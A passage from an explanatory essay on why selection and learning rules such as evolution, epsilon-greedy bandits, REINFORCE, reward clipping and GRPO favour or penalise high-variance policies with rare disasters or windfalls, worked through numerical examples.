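The safe agent has almost no advantage over B. These figures are probably still too high, because Hintze and colleagues' simulations best matched about half the effect Gillespie predicted. The caution that evolved in their model is mainly an aversion to gambles that usually pay nothing, so it barely affects a policy with rare disasters. If half of a population of 100 instead plays the mirror image of B, a policy with rare windfalls, there is a 61% chance that none of those 50 agents wins in the first generation and the strategy disappears at once.

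The formula also suggests why population size mattered in the simulations. When s equals σ²/N, Ns is the same at every population size, so the safe agent's chance relative to pure luck hardly changes. But the penalty per generation shrinks as the population grows, while mutation keeps replacing 1% of strategies with random ones. At N = 10,000, the penalty on the χ = 0.5 gamble is 0.0001, one hundredth of the mutation rate, so mutation probably outweighs it.

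Hintze and colleagues connect their result to human history. Anthropologists have estimated that people lived in groups of about 150 for much of their past, though the total population was far larger. The researchers therefore simulated 128 groups of 128 agents, 16,384 in all, and let agents migrate between groups. Safe strategies still evolved, even when half of each group moved every generation. When the researchers kept the total population fixed and varied group size, smaller groups again evolved more cautious strategies.

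This shows that caution could have evolved in small groups, but the result depends on the model's assumptions that each group keeps a constant size and that agents compete only within their own group. If a group could grow when one member had unusually many offspring, while neighbouring groups shrank, those offspring would compete less with one another and the penalty on variance would fall.

The effect also requires a rare gamble with high stakes, and Hintze and colleagues suggest competition for mates as an example. If an animal plays the same gamble 100 times and its number of offspring depends on the average payoff, the variance falls by a factor of 100. A guaranteed income similarly reduces the variance relative to the squared mean. Adding 9 to every payoff raises the mean from 1 to 10, which reduces this ratio by a factor of 100. Foraging decisions are frequent and individually small,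 so this mechanism poorly explains caution in animals such as foraging bees. Researchers have looked to evolved learning rules to explain it instead.

### Bet-hedging and mixed populations

When all followers of a strategy share the same risk, the strategy can gain by accepting a lower mean growth rate in exchange for less variance. A strategy that multiplies by 1.48 every generation has a lower mean than the variable strategy's 1.5 but a higher geometric mean than its 1.45. After 100 generations, the steady strategy typically has about seven and a half times as many followers as the variable one. Biologists call this trade bet-hedging.

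*Navigating Uncertainty* (Calvo, Muñoz and Galla, 2024) distinguishes two forms of bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows a strategy whose success varies little between good and bad generations. In diversifying bet-hedging, a population splits into types that do well in different conditions. Researchers have proposed examples among viruses, bacteria, insects and plants, although the paper notes some debate over the strength of the evidence.

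Heller and Nehama give an example of how much diversification can increase population growth. A safe option gives every animal one offspring. A risky option gives everyone who takes it either 4 offspring or 0.25, with equal probability. If the whole population takes the safe option, its size stays constant. If everyone takes the risky option, the geometric mean growth factor is also √(4 × 0.25) = 1. But if half take each option, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so the population grows by a factor of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per generation in the long run.

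They ask which mixture of attitudes to risk produces the best split for any choice of this kind. The answer depends on the arithmetic and harmonic means of y, the number of offspring from the risky option. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/y. If the safe option gives at least as many offspring as the arithmetic mean, everyone should take the safe option. If it gives no more than the harmonic mean, everyone should take the risky one. If it falls between the two means, the population should split.

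The strategy with growth factors 1.6 and 0.6 has an arithmetic mean of 1.5 and a harmonic mean of about 1.37. If the alternative is a constant growth factor of 1.5, which gives the two strategies equal arithmetic means, the population grows fastest when nobody takes the risk. If the alternative is a constant 1.45, the population grows fastest when about 57% take the risk. It then grows by a factor of about 1.466 per generation, compared with about 1.45 if everybody makes the same choice.

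Economists measure aversion to risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person. Someone with a coefficient of 1 values a gamble at its geometric mean, and someone with a 2 values it at its harmonic mean. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices and compared the growth of different populations with the best possible growth.

| Population | Growth lost relative to the best possible |
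|---|---|
| Everyone always takes the safe option | 29.8% |
| Everyone has coefficient 0 | 7.7% |
| Everyone has coefficient 1 | 2.1% |
| Everyone has coefficient 2 | 7.6% |
| Coefficients spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

The even spread does nearly as well as any population could. Its members would disagree about shared risks, but they would all be indifferent to the variance of independent risks, because only shared risks slow growth. Selection of this kind would therefore not produce a uniform dislike of variance.

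Heller and Nehama work out which population grows fastest, but they don't simulate how mutation and selection would produce it. They also allow only one risky option per generation. As evidence, they cite an analysis of life insurance data in which about 80% of people had risk aversion coefficients between 0 and 2. Those data concern money rather than offspring, and people may have acquired their attitudes to risk in other ways.

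### When variance pays

An animal's payoff, such as the food it finds, doesn't always turn into offspring in proportion. Calvo and colleagues study a model in which large payoffs, good or bad, have a limited effect. A single mutant enters a population of fixed size. At each step, chance picks one individual to reproduce and another to die. If they are of different types, the replacement goes ahead with probability

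1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the reproducing individual's payoff minus the other's, and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. Because this probability can't go below 0 or above 1, losing by 99 is hardly worse than losing by 10.

This favours B. Compared with A, B gains 1 in good conditions and loses 99 in bad ones. Suppose that β is 1 and that conditions change at every step and are bad 1% of the time. A mutant with policy B then wins about 73% of contests against A in good conditions and almost none in bad ones, for an average of about 72%. By Calvo and colleagues' formula, its descendants would have about a 62% chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. A mutant with policy A in a population of B would win only 28% of contests and almost never take over. If β were 0.01, success would change nearly in proportion to payoffs, and the B mutant's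 chance of taking over would fall to about 1.04%.

The researchers found the same pattern more generally for conditions that change quickly. When good conditions are more common than bad ones, a mutant can improve its chances by raising its variance, even if this somewhat lowers its mean payoff. When bad conditions are more common, so that the mutant depends on rare windfalls, lower variance is better.

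A mutant that relies on rare windfalls can succeed if conditions change slowly, because a favourable spell may last long enough for its descendants to take over. In one simulation, conditions changed about once every ten generations, and a mutant with a lower average payoff than the residents went through booms and collapses. It could take over if one boom lasted long enough. If conditions never change during a takeover, the mirror image of B succeeds whenever it arrives in good conditions, which is 1% of the time. In a population of 1,000, that is ten times the 0.1% chance it would have by luck alone.

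Calvo and colleagues also restate their results in terms of fitness (reproductive success) rather than payoff. When conditions change quickly, selection depends only on average fitness, not its variance. B's advantage in payoff terms comes from converting payoff to fitness, which caps the damage from each loss and so raises B's average fitness above A's.

### Slow selection by death or bankruptcy

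Selection can also act on things that don't reproduce. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A fast inner process learns from convenient measures, such as a company's count of daily users. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, removes whatever fails in reality. The outer process is hard to game but gives very little information, since a bankruptcy is a single result of millions of decisions.

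Bankruptcy can break the tie between A and B. A firm that starts with 50 in reserve and follows B has a 21% chance of failing within its first 24 attempts, before it has saved enough to cover the loss. A firm that follows A never goes bankrupt. With 1,000 in reserve, a B firm would go bankrupt only if many failures came close together, and the chance of that ever happening is less than one in 100,000. The penalty for following B thus depends on how close a firm is to bankruptcy, and designers can create the same effect by putting a survival limit on an artificial agent.

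The essay argues that companies vary and undergo selection but can't copy themselves accurately, so good practices don't build up over generations as useful traits do in living things. Removing failed firms therefore doesn't produce more cautious ones, though the survivors may be steadier on average simply because many risky firms are gone.

The essay's main AI example is a system that learned to play team capture-the-flag. Each of its 30 agents learned by reinforcement from points within a match. An outer process then ranked the agents by matches won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. A win-or-lose score limits the penalty for a disaster, because a crushing defeat counts the same as a narrow one. An agent that won 99 matches and lost the hundredth catastrophically would rank very high.

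### Ranking candidates in evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate policies, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. Many such algorithms use only the ranking of the scores, which changes the outcome for A and B.

Suppose half of a large population follows policy A and half follows policy B. The algorithm scores each candidate once and keeps the top half. The B candidates that score 2 make up 49.5% of the population, and all of them survive. A candidates, which score 1, fill the remaining places, so B makes up 99% of the survivors after one generation. In the next generation, more than half of the candidates score 2, so A disappears. A candidate that scores −98 is no worse off than one that scores 0.9, because either score puts it at the bottom.

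A wins just as quickly against the mirror image. Only 1% of the mirror-image policies get the windfall, so A makes up 99% of the survivors after one generation. Selection by rank therefore has opposite effects on B and its mirror image, even though they have equal variance.

The result also depends on what fraction of candidates survive. Suppose the algorithm scores each candidate on n trials, with n below 100. B spreads if its chance of having no failures in those trials, 0.99ⁿ, is greater than the fraction that survives, and A spreads if that chance is smaller. With one trial each, B spreads whenever the algorithm discards more than 1% of the population. The mirror-image policy, which has rare windfalls instead of rare failures, spreads if its chance of at least one windfall, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, is greater than the fraction that survives.

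| Selection rule in a large population | A against B | A against the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in proportion to total score, with 98 added to every score | Tie | Tie |
| One trial, top half survives | B spreads | A spreads |
| One trial, worst 0.5% removed | A spreads | A spreads |
| One trial, only the best 0.5% survive | B spreads | Mirror image spreads |
| 99 trials, top half survives | A spreads | Mirror image spreads |

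A can still be eliminated when every candidate faces the same random conditions. All B candidates then fail together in the first generation one time in a hundred, but in the other 99 they all do well, and a top-half rule removes every A candidate. When the shared failure comes later, all the candidates score −98, and the algorithm still refills the population from among them, whereas a natural population would have died out.

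Mutation can make selection favor safer policies even when returns have no variance. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that a small random change to a safe robot controller may produce an unsafe one. Suppose two controllers perform equally well and 1% of each one's copies mutate. Every mutant of the fragile controller fails, while mutants of the robust one still work. The fragile line then loses 1% of its copies each generation, and after 100 generations it has about 37% as many as the robust line. In the same way, selection disfavors a policy that walks along a cliff edge if slightly clumsier copies of it would fall. This effect depends on the average number of surviving copies, so a large population doesn't weaken it.

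Lehman also notes that experiments in evolutionary robotics often test a controller in the same situations in which it evolved, so a failure that occurs only in other situations affects neither its ranking nor its test results. When failures do affect the scores, whether evolution selects against variance depends on the selection rule.

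## Learners that stop trying what has hurt them

Rare losses can also count against a policy as a single learner learns, without any births, deaths or bankruptcies. A learner that chooses its own trials tends to avoid options that have gone badly, so it collects little further evidence about them. If a bad result was only bad luck, the learner may never find out.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter that reviews the research, illustrates it with restaurants. A customer who has an unusually bad meal at a good restaurant underestimates it and stays away, so the mistake lasts. If the customer instead overestimates a poor restaurant after an unusually good meal, they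 come back and soon correct the mistake.

The learner therefore tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. Options with variable results produce larger errors in both directions, so the learner underestimates them more than steady ones and ends up avoiding them, even though variance is not part of its goals.

Suppose a learner tries policy B once and gets −98. If it then sticks to policy A, it never corrects its estimate of B. A learner that gets 2 also misestimates B, whose true mean is 1, but it keeps trying B, and later failures lower its estimate.

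### Trying an option less often

The bias can arise even if the learner samples an option less after a poor start, rather than giving it up completely. Denrell (2024) considers such a learner in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. The option's payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The average over all samples has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

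This happens because the first two samples count for more in the final average when they are bad. If they average +1, the learner takes ten more samples, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3.

Denrell proves that the expected final average is too low for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better start always leads to a larger second sample. The same holds if the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs. If the learner instead samples more after a poor start, the final average is too high.

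For B, suppose a learner tries it once, then ten more times after a success but only once more after a failure. The expected final average is 12/11 after a success and −48.5 after a failure, so overall it is

0.99 × 12/11 + 0.01 × (−48.5) ≈ 0.6,

well below the true mean of 1. Yet about 90% of these learners see no failure at all and put B's value at 2. Denrell also shows that most learners underestimate the option, but only for symmetric distributions. With B, a small minority holds a very low estimate while the majority is too optimistic.

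A Bayesian learner starts from a range of possible values, updates it by the rules of probability, and accounts for the size of its sample. If its starting assumptions are correct, its average belief is unbiased however it samples. But when both the starting range and the payoffs follow bell curves, Denrell finds that most learners end up below the starting average. Those with a poor start collect little data and stay slightly below it, while those with a good start collect more, which pushes some below the average and others far above it.

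Denrell notes that the bias in the learner's averages disappears as the number of samples grows. But the learner's choices may still be lopsided, because they depend on which option is ahead, not on how far ahead it is.

### The ε-greedy rule with A and B

At step t, the ε-greedy rule picks at random from all the options with probability εₜ, and otherwise takes the option with the best average so far. With two options, it therefore tries the one with the lower average with probability εₜ/2.

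Suppose the rule has tried A and B once each. B is ahead with probability 0.99, so the rule nearly always chooses B until B's first failure. There is a 63% chance that this failure comes before the 100th try, in which case B's average drops below A's.

A failure on the 50th try, for example, lowers B's average from 2 to 0. B then needs 51 successes in a row to regain the higher average, which has a 60% chance of happening. At a constant exploration rate of 10%, the learner tries B once every 20 steps, so 51 tries take about 1,000 steps. If exploration shrinks as 1/t, the learner tries B only about ½ ln(T/s) times between step s and step T. Reaching 51 tries would require T to be about 10⁴⁴ times s, so in practice B never recovers.

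If the first failure comes after the 100th try, B stays ahead for the moment. But the chance that it has led the whole time is 12% after 1,000 tries and 4% after 10,000, and it is certain to fall behind eventually. If both policies instead get the same fixed number of tries, B's chance of leading settles near one half.

The mirror image of B, which has a rare return of 100, does worse at the start. Its first try returns 0 with probability 0.99, which immediately puts it behind A. It then needs 100 tries on average to get its first return of 100, or about 2,000 steps at 10% exploration.

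### Why the preference grows with time

Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, prove under three conditions that the rule's probability of choosing a constant option over variable ones of the same mean approaches one:

- The exploration rate εₜ shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, so the rule never stops trying any option.
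- One option has a constant payoff, and no other option has a higher mean.
- The payoffs of all the other options have continuous distributions that are symmetric around their means.

The proof follows the variable option's total payoff, measured relative to the constant option. This total rises and falls at random, with no tendency in either direction. The rule tries the variable option at nearly every step while the total is positive, so the total changes quickly. Once the total is negative, the rule rarely tries the option, and the total changes so slowly that it usually stays negative for a long time. The total is therefore negative at most steps.

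Haupt and Narayanan make this precise by looking at the time since the total last crossed zero, which tends to grow. If the total is positive now, it must have stayed positive throughout that time while moving at nearly every step. The probability that a random walk stays positive for n moves is about 1/√(πn), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Policy B doesn't meet the third condition, because it has only two possible returns and they are far from symmetric. In a simulation with asymmetric payoffs, the rule still chose the constant option most of the time. But those payoffs followed an exponential distribution, whose extreme values are high, so they were skewed in the opposite direction from B's returns.

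The argument about speed doesn't depend on symmetry, and it also works for a constant exploration rate. B's total relative to A has an expected value of zero at every step, so its positive and negative values must balance. Its typical distance from zero is proportional to the square root of how often the rule tries B on that side. The total must therefore spend less time on the positive side, where it moves further. In the long run, B is ahead with probability

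√(ε/2) / [√(ε/2) + √(1 − ε/2)].

This is about 19% when ε is 10% and 7% when ε is 1%. It reaches 50% only when ε is 100% and the rule ignores results completely. The formula doesn't include the variance or shape of the distribution, so the mirror image has the same long-run figures and differs only in how it starts.

In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the preference for less variable options was weaker when no option was constant. The rule chose among three options with a mean payoff of zero and payoffs spread evenly over ranges of different widths. It chose the narrowest most often and the widest least often, but didn't settle on one.

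Haupt and Narayanan focus mainly on systems that recommend products. If a platform can measure customers' reactions to its own brand more precisely than to a rival's, its algorithm may favour its own brand without anyone intending it, even when customers like both equally.

### When the riskier option is better

If the options have different means, the ε-greedy rule eventually finds the best one under the same conditions on exploration. The preference for steadiness is then temporary, but it can last a long time. In one simulation, the safe option always gave a reward of 0, and the risky one gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the rule still chose the safe option more than half the time.

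The simulation also included a third, clearly worse option and used an exploration rate of 1/t. At that rate, the learner explores a neglected option only 2.3 times on average between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, so a mistaken estimate can persist for most of a long run.

A small advantage in mean return would help B very little. If its good return were 2.01 instead of 2, B would need 50 successes instead of 51 to regain the lead after a failure on the 50th try.

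### Whether this is overfitting

Calling this overfitting is partly right, because the process starts with bad luck in the sample. But in ordinary overfitting the sample doesn't depend on what the learner has concluded so far, whereas the results that may have misled an ε-greedy learner also affect how often it tries B.

A learner that settles on A also shows no drop in performance on new attempts. To detect the bias, someone would have to test B, the option the learner has neglected.

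If the exploration rate is constant, the rule keeps trying B indefinitely, and B's measured average converges to its true value. But even when the estimate is almost exactly right, B is still behind by a tiny margin most of the time, and the rule treats a tiny margin the same as a large one. Running the same rule longer therefore improves the estimate but doesn't remove the preference against B.

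### Ways of exploring that remove the preference

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the rule would choose that option at that step. If B had a 5% chance of being chosen, the correction multiplies its payoff by 1/√0.05, or about 4.5. The total then makes rare but large moves when B is behind and frequent but small ones when B is ahead. Its variance per step is the same on both sides, so the total spends equal time on each.

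This makes the rule risk-neutral between two options with mean zero, one of them constant, if there is enough exploration. In simulations, an exploration rate of t^(−0.49) was enough and 1/t was not. Adding a third, worse option made the rule prefer the safer of the other two again. In a simulation, dividing by the full probability instead of its square root made the rule prefer the risky option, even though dividing this way gives an unbiased estimate of each option's value.

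The other correction is optimism. It adds a bonus to each option's average,

ρ√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the rule has tried the option and ρ sets the size of the bonus. While the rule ignores an option, N stays the same and log t keeps growing, so the bonus rises until the option gets another try. Haupt and Narayanan show that this makes the rule risk-neutral among any number of options with the same mean, provided that ρ is large enough. In their simulations, with payoffs between −1 and 1, a ρ of 2 was sufficient and a ρ of 0.02 was not.

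The ρ needed depends on how widely the payoffs vary. Suppose the rule has tried A and B 50 times each and B has just failed for the first time, leaving averages of 1 for A and 0 for B. Without random exploration, the rule would return to B only after about 360,000 steps if ρ were 2, but after about 22 more tries of A if ρ were 20. But a designer who has not yet seen B fail cannot tell from B's record that the rule needs the larger bonus.

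| How the learner collects or weighs its data | Long-run choice between a steady and a variable option of equal mean |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of trials, fixed in advance | Almost even |
| ε-greedy, exploration shrinking to zero | Steady option, with probability approaching one |
| ε-greedy, 10% exploration throughout | Steady option ahead about 81% of the time |
| Payoffs divided by square root of choice probability, two options, enough exploration | Even |
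| Payoffs divided by full choice probability | Variable option |
| Optimism with a large enough bonus | Even |
| Optimism with too small a bonus | Steady option |

### Foraging bees

Live bumblebees show a similar preference. In an experiment by Leslie Real, every blue flower contained 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers contained 6 microlitres and the rest were empty. The averages were equal, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers.

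The usual explanation is that bees value each extra drop less than the one before. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues tested whether learning alone could produce the preference. They evolved simulated bees, each with 28 genes that set the structure of its small neural network and how it learned from rewards. Each bee made 100 landings, and its chance of becoming a parent depended only on how much nectar it collected on average. The flowers swapped contents at a random point in each bee's life, so a bee had to learn quickly to do well. After 500 generations, five of ten runs had produced bees that learned from rewards.

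The researchers then offered these bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees clearly preferred the constant flowers. But the constant flower had also been the richer one during evolution, so the bees could have inherited a preference for constant flowers. Niv and colleagues therefore evolved new populations with two kinds of constant flower, one holding 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3. These bees also avoided variable flowers, even though they had evolved without them.

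The cause was how fast they learned. After each visit, a bee moves its estimate W of that flower's value towards the reward R it has just received:

W ← W + η(R − W).

The evolved learning rate η was about 0.8. One empty flower therefore lowers the bee's estimate for variable flowers from 1 to 0.2, below the 0.5 it expects from the constant flower. The bee then mostly visits constant flowers, so the low estimate stays. Evolution favoured fast learning because the flowers changed, and fast learning was enough to make bees avoid variable flowers, even without selection against variance.

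Niv and colleagues also prove that when a constant and a variable flower have equal means, a bee of this kind visits the variable one less than half the time at any learning rate above zero, and less often at higher rates. The proof assumes that the bee's choices respond fairly smoothly to its estimates, meaning that the reciprocal of the probability of choosing the variable flower is a convex function of W.

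The ε-greedy rule switches abruptly, so it doesn't satisfy that assumption, and with policy B the result can reverse. At a learning rate of 0.8, a failure takes the estimate of B from 2 to −78. The next three successes bring it to −14, −1.2 and 1.36, which is above A's value of 1. With 10% exploration, those three tries take about 60 steps, while B fails only once in 100 tries. The learner therefore chooses B about 62% of the time. It chooses B's mirror image only about 5% of the time, because the effect of a rare windfall on the estimate also fades quickly.

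### Rules that adjust probabilities directly

Some learning rules raise or lower the probability of an action according to the payoff it has just produced, rather than comparing averages. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, work out which rules of this general kind favour safe actions. They call a rule monotonically risk-averse if its next step is never expected to lower the total probability of choosing the safest actions, whatever the payoffs are.

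A rule passes this test if it meets two conditions. First, when all actions have the same distribution of payoffs, the rule must not, on average, move towards any of them. Second, the new probability of each action the learner did not choose must be a convex function of the payoff. The new probability of the chosen action is then concave in the payoff, so an unusually good payoff raises it by less than an equally unusual bad payoff lowers it.

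A rule proposed by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev in 1995 passes the test. It gives each action a score, adds every payoff to the score of the action that produced it, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their scores. Suppose A and B both start with a score of 100, and we add 98 to every return to avoid negative numbers. After one step, the expected probability of choosing A rises only from 50% to 50.03%, so the rule shifts towards safety very weakly in this example.

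Oyarzun and Sarin show that risk-averse learning rules that adjust slowly almost always settle on the safest actions, as long as their response to risk doesn't fade. Roth and Erev's original rule may not meet that condition, because each new payoff matters less as its scores grow.

Rules that choose actions in proportion to their average past payoffs fail the test. Even when all actions are identical, such a rule can be expected to drift towards an action whose payoff it currently underestimates. This doesn't contradict the result on ε-greedy, because Oyarzun and Sarin require caution at every step, while Haupt and Narayanan's theorem concerns the long run.

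A rule published by John Cross in 1973 is risk-neutral. If an action has probability σ and produces a payoff x between 0 and 1, its new probability is

σ + (1 − σ)x.

This is linear in x, so gains and losses of equal size have equal and opposite effects. With A and B rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, the expected change in their probabilities is zero at every step. Each learner still ends up committed to one of the two, but if the learners start at even odds, half settle on A and half on B.

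## What training on average reward does with variance

Cross's rule is risk-neutral because each payoff changes the probabilities in proportion to its size. The simplest methods for training neural networks on reward share this property, so on average they don't push towards A or B. Some common modifications to these methods break the proportionality.

### The average step

A network that chooses between A and B has many parameters, but one is enough to show the calculation. Let p be the probability of choosing B, and let θ be the log-odds of B, ln(p/(1 − p)). REINFORCE makes an attempt, observes the return R, and multiplies it by the rate at which the log-probability of the choice changes with θ. This rate is 1 − p for B and −p for A. With a step size of η, the new value of θ is

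- θ + η(1 − p)R after choosing B;
- θ − ηpR after choosing A.

If μ_A and μ_B are the two mean returns, the average change in θ is

p × η(1 − p)μ_B − (1 − p) × ηpμ_A = ηp(1 − p)(μ_B − μ_A).

*Small steps no more* (2025), a mathematical study of this method, derives the same expression. Since A and B both have a mean of 1, the average change is zero at every p.

At p = 0.5, for example, choosing A lowers θ by 0.5η, a success with B raises it by η, and a failure with B lowers it by 49η. These events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.495 and 0.005, so the expected change in θ is zero. The formula doesn't include the variance, so the expected change is also zero for the mirror image of B.

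Evolution can penalise variance because population sizes multiply over generations. The payoff is the growth factor, so its logarithm matters and large losses count for more. In training, the odds of choosing B also multiply from one update to the next, but the return R enters as an exponent. Choosing B multiplies its odds by e^(η(1−p)R), so the log-odds change in proportion to R, and the arithmetic mean of R determines their long-run direction.

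*Small steps no more* also proves that the method eventually settles on the option with the highest mean, at any constant step size. The proof assumes that no two options have the same mean, so it doesn't cover the choice between A and B. If B's good return were 2.01 instead of 2, the proof would apply and the method would eventually settle on B despite its failures, but this could take a very long time. At p = 0.5, the average step towards B would be about 0.0025η, while the standard deviation of a step is about 3.6η. If p stayed near one half, the accumulated drift would take about two million steps to match the accumulated noise.

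### What noise can do in one run

Movements that average zero over many runs can still be large in any one run. Suppose η is 0.1 and the learner starts at even odds. If B fails on the first attempt, θ falls by 4.9 and the probability of choosing B drops from 50% to 0.7%. The learner then tries B only about once in 135 steps, and even without another failure it would need roughly 1,400 steps to return to even odds. A policy-gradient learner can therefore also show something like the hot stove effect.

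A late failure matters much less. If the learner already chooses B with probability p = 0.99, the same loss lowers p only to 0.989, because the update includes the factor 1 − p. Whether a run ends up with A or B can therefore depend on when the first failure happens.

Large steps also shift the average probability slightly, even though the average log-odds stay the same. After one step from even odds with η = 0.1, the average probability of choosing B is 50.4% if B has rare disasters, because a disaster can't push the probability below zero, and 49.6% if B has rare windfalls instead, because a windfall can't push it above one. With η = 0.001, both shifts are negligible.

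Designers usually subtract a baseline b from each return to reduce noise. The baseline doesn't change the average step, because its average contributions, −p(1 − p)b from choosing B and +p(1 − p)b from choosing A, cancel. But it can change individual runs. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of baselines whose updates had equal variance. The lower baseline made the learner commit quickly to one option, sometimes the wrong one, while the higher baseline kept it trying alternatives for longer.

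A low baseline makes almost every result look good, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. In one experiment, the better option always paid 1, the worse one always paid 0, and the baseline was −1. Chung and colleagues ran the learner 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. It got stuck on the worse option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

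The payoffs in that experiment had no variance, so the mistakes can't reflect an aversion to variance. The learner used natural policy gradient, which changes the policy more after an improbable action. Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable convergence result for ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that natural policy gradient can be guaranteed to converge to the best policy if the baseline is the policy's average return, and suggests that this baseline works mainly by reducing premature commitment.

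Premature commitment will often favour B, because B beats A on every attempt until its first failure, and a training run may commit before that failure happens. Premature commitment would usually work against a policy with the opposite pattern, which returns 0 until its first large reward.

A third, worse option can make a small lead between two equally good options grow. The average change in an option's parameter is η times its probability times the amount by which its mean exceeds the policy's overall average. Suppose A and B each return 1 on average, and the learner chooses A 60% of the time, B 30%, and an option that returns 0 the remaining 10%. The overall average is 0.9, so A's parameter rises by 0.06η on average and B's by 0.03η. A therefore gains on B, but B would gain on A if their probabilities were swapped.

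Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study this feedback in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, with language models that can reach a correct answer in several ways. In a small simulated task, the policy started with equal probabilities for three equally rewarded correct answers. Training amplified whichever one happened to come up more often, until the policy gave almost only that one. Lochab and colleagues explain that the objective doesn't favor any of the correct answers, so the training process determines which one dominates. If training draws K answers per question, an answer with probability far below 1/K will rarely appear, so training is unlikely to bring it back.

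The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* argues that standard updates can keep reinforcing a single action without limit. It proposes comparing each reward with the learner's estimate for the chosen action, instead of its estimate for the whole situation. In a simple example, the log-odds then settle at the difference between the two actions' estimates. But the example uses a learning rate of 1, so each estimate equals the latest reward. A single failure would leave the odds of choosing B at e^(−99), and the learner would in practice never try it again. One commenter attributed the unstable estimates to the learning rate, but the premature commitment to poor exploration.

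### Two walks beside a cliff

The cliff-walking experiment in *Beyond Expectations* tests a near-tie of this kind with a trained policy. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and either outcome ends the attempt. The discount factor makes a late arrival worth less than an early one, so a detour lowers the return even though individual steps carry no penalty.

A safe route and a risky one can have about the same average reward. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, falling earns −1, and each step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.95. A detour that always reaches the goal after 16 steps is worth 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. A shorter route that reaches the goal after 8 steps with probability 85%, and otherwise ends in a fall after 4 steps, is also worth about 0.44.

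In the experiment, the REINFORCE policy fell more often than the policy trained to take risk into account, although their average returns were almost equal. This fits the calculation above, since REINFORCE has no term that would steer it away from falls when arriving faster offsets their effect on average return. It doesn't show that REINFORCE tends to produce riskier policies, because the paper describes one learned policy of each kind, and another REINFORCE run with similarly close returns might have produced a policy that takes the detour.

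An older textbook example seems to show the opposite. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step. If it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. It moves at random 10% of the time to explore. Two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, estimate how many points will follow each move. With Q-learning, the agent learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and often falls during training because of its random moves. With SARSA, it learns to walk farther from the edge and earns more points during training.

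The difference comes from how each method estimates what happens after a move. Q-learning's estimate uses the best available next move, while SARSA's uses the move the agent actually makes, including random ones. About one random move in four goes towards the cliff, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall and loses 2.5 points on average. Over ten squares, the average loss is roughly 25 points. Walking one row further away adds two steps, which loses 2 points but avoids nearly all the falls.

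SARSA's detour is therefore correct for an agent that sometimes moves at random, and it doesn't come from a penalty on variance. If the designers gradually reduce the random moves to zero while learning continues, SARSA also learns the shortest route. If they instead stop training and then remove the random moves, the agent keeps taking a detour it no longer needs.

This gives some support to the forum comment that training is less likely to find a policy if a slightly less competent version of it does very badly. Random exploration makes the agent follow clumsier versions of its policy during training, and the resulting falls lower its average return. But this effect doesn't distinguish A from B, because B's 1% failure rate already includes everything that can go wrong, and B's mean is still 1.

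### Clipped rewards

Some designers clip rewards, replacing anything outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, so that a single extreme reward can't disrupt training. This hides how large a loss was. With limits of −10 and 10, B's failure counts as −10, and its mean rises to

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−10) = 1.88.

Training then favours B over A by a wide margin, even though it is still maximising an average.

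| Rewards clipped to the range | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| −10 to 10 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| −50 to 50 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| −100 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrowest range is an exception because it removes B's extra point on good attempts as well as most of its loss. Clipping puts the mirror image at a disadvantage until the range includes its full return of 100.

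These figures apply when B receives the whole loss as one reward. If B lost 1 point on each of 98 successive steps, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would not change the total loss. So the effect of clipping also depends on how the designers spread the reward over time.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models, hides the size of a loss in a different way. For each question, the model produces a group of N answers. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward lies from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

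score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose seven of eight attempts return 2 and the other returns −98. The failure scores −√7, or about −2.65, and each success scores about 0.38. If the failure had returned −1,000,000 instead, the scores would be exactly the same, because the standard deviation would grow in the same proportion as the distances from the mean.

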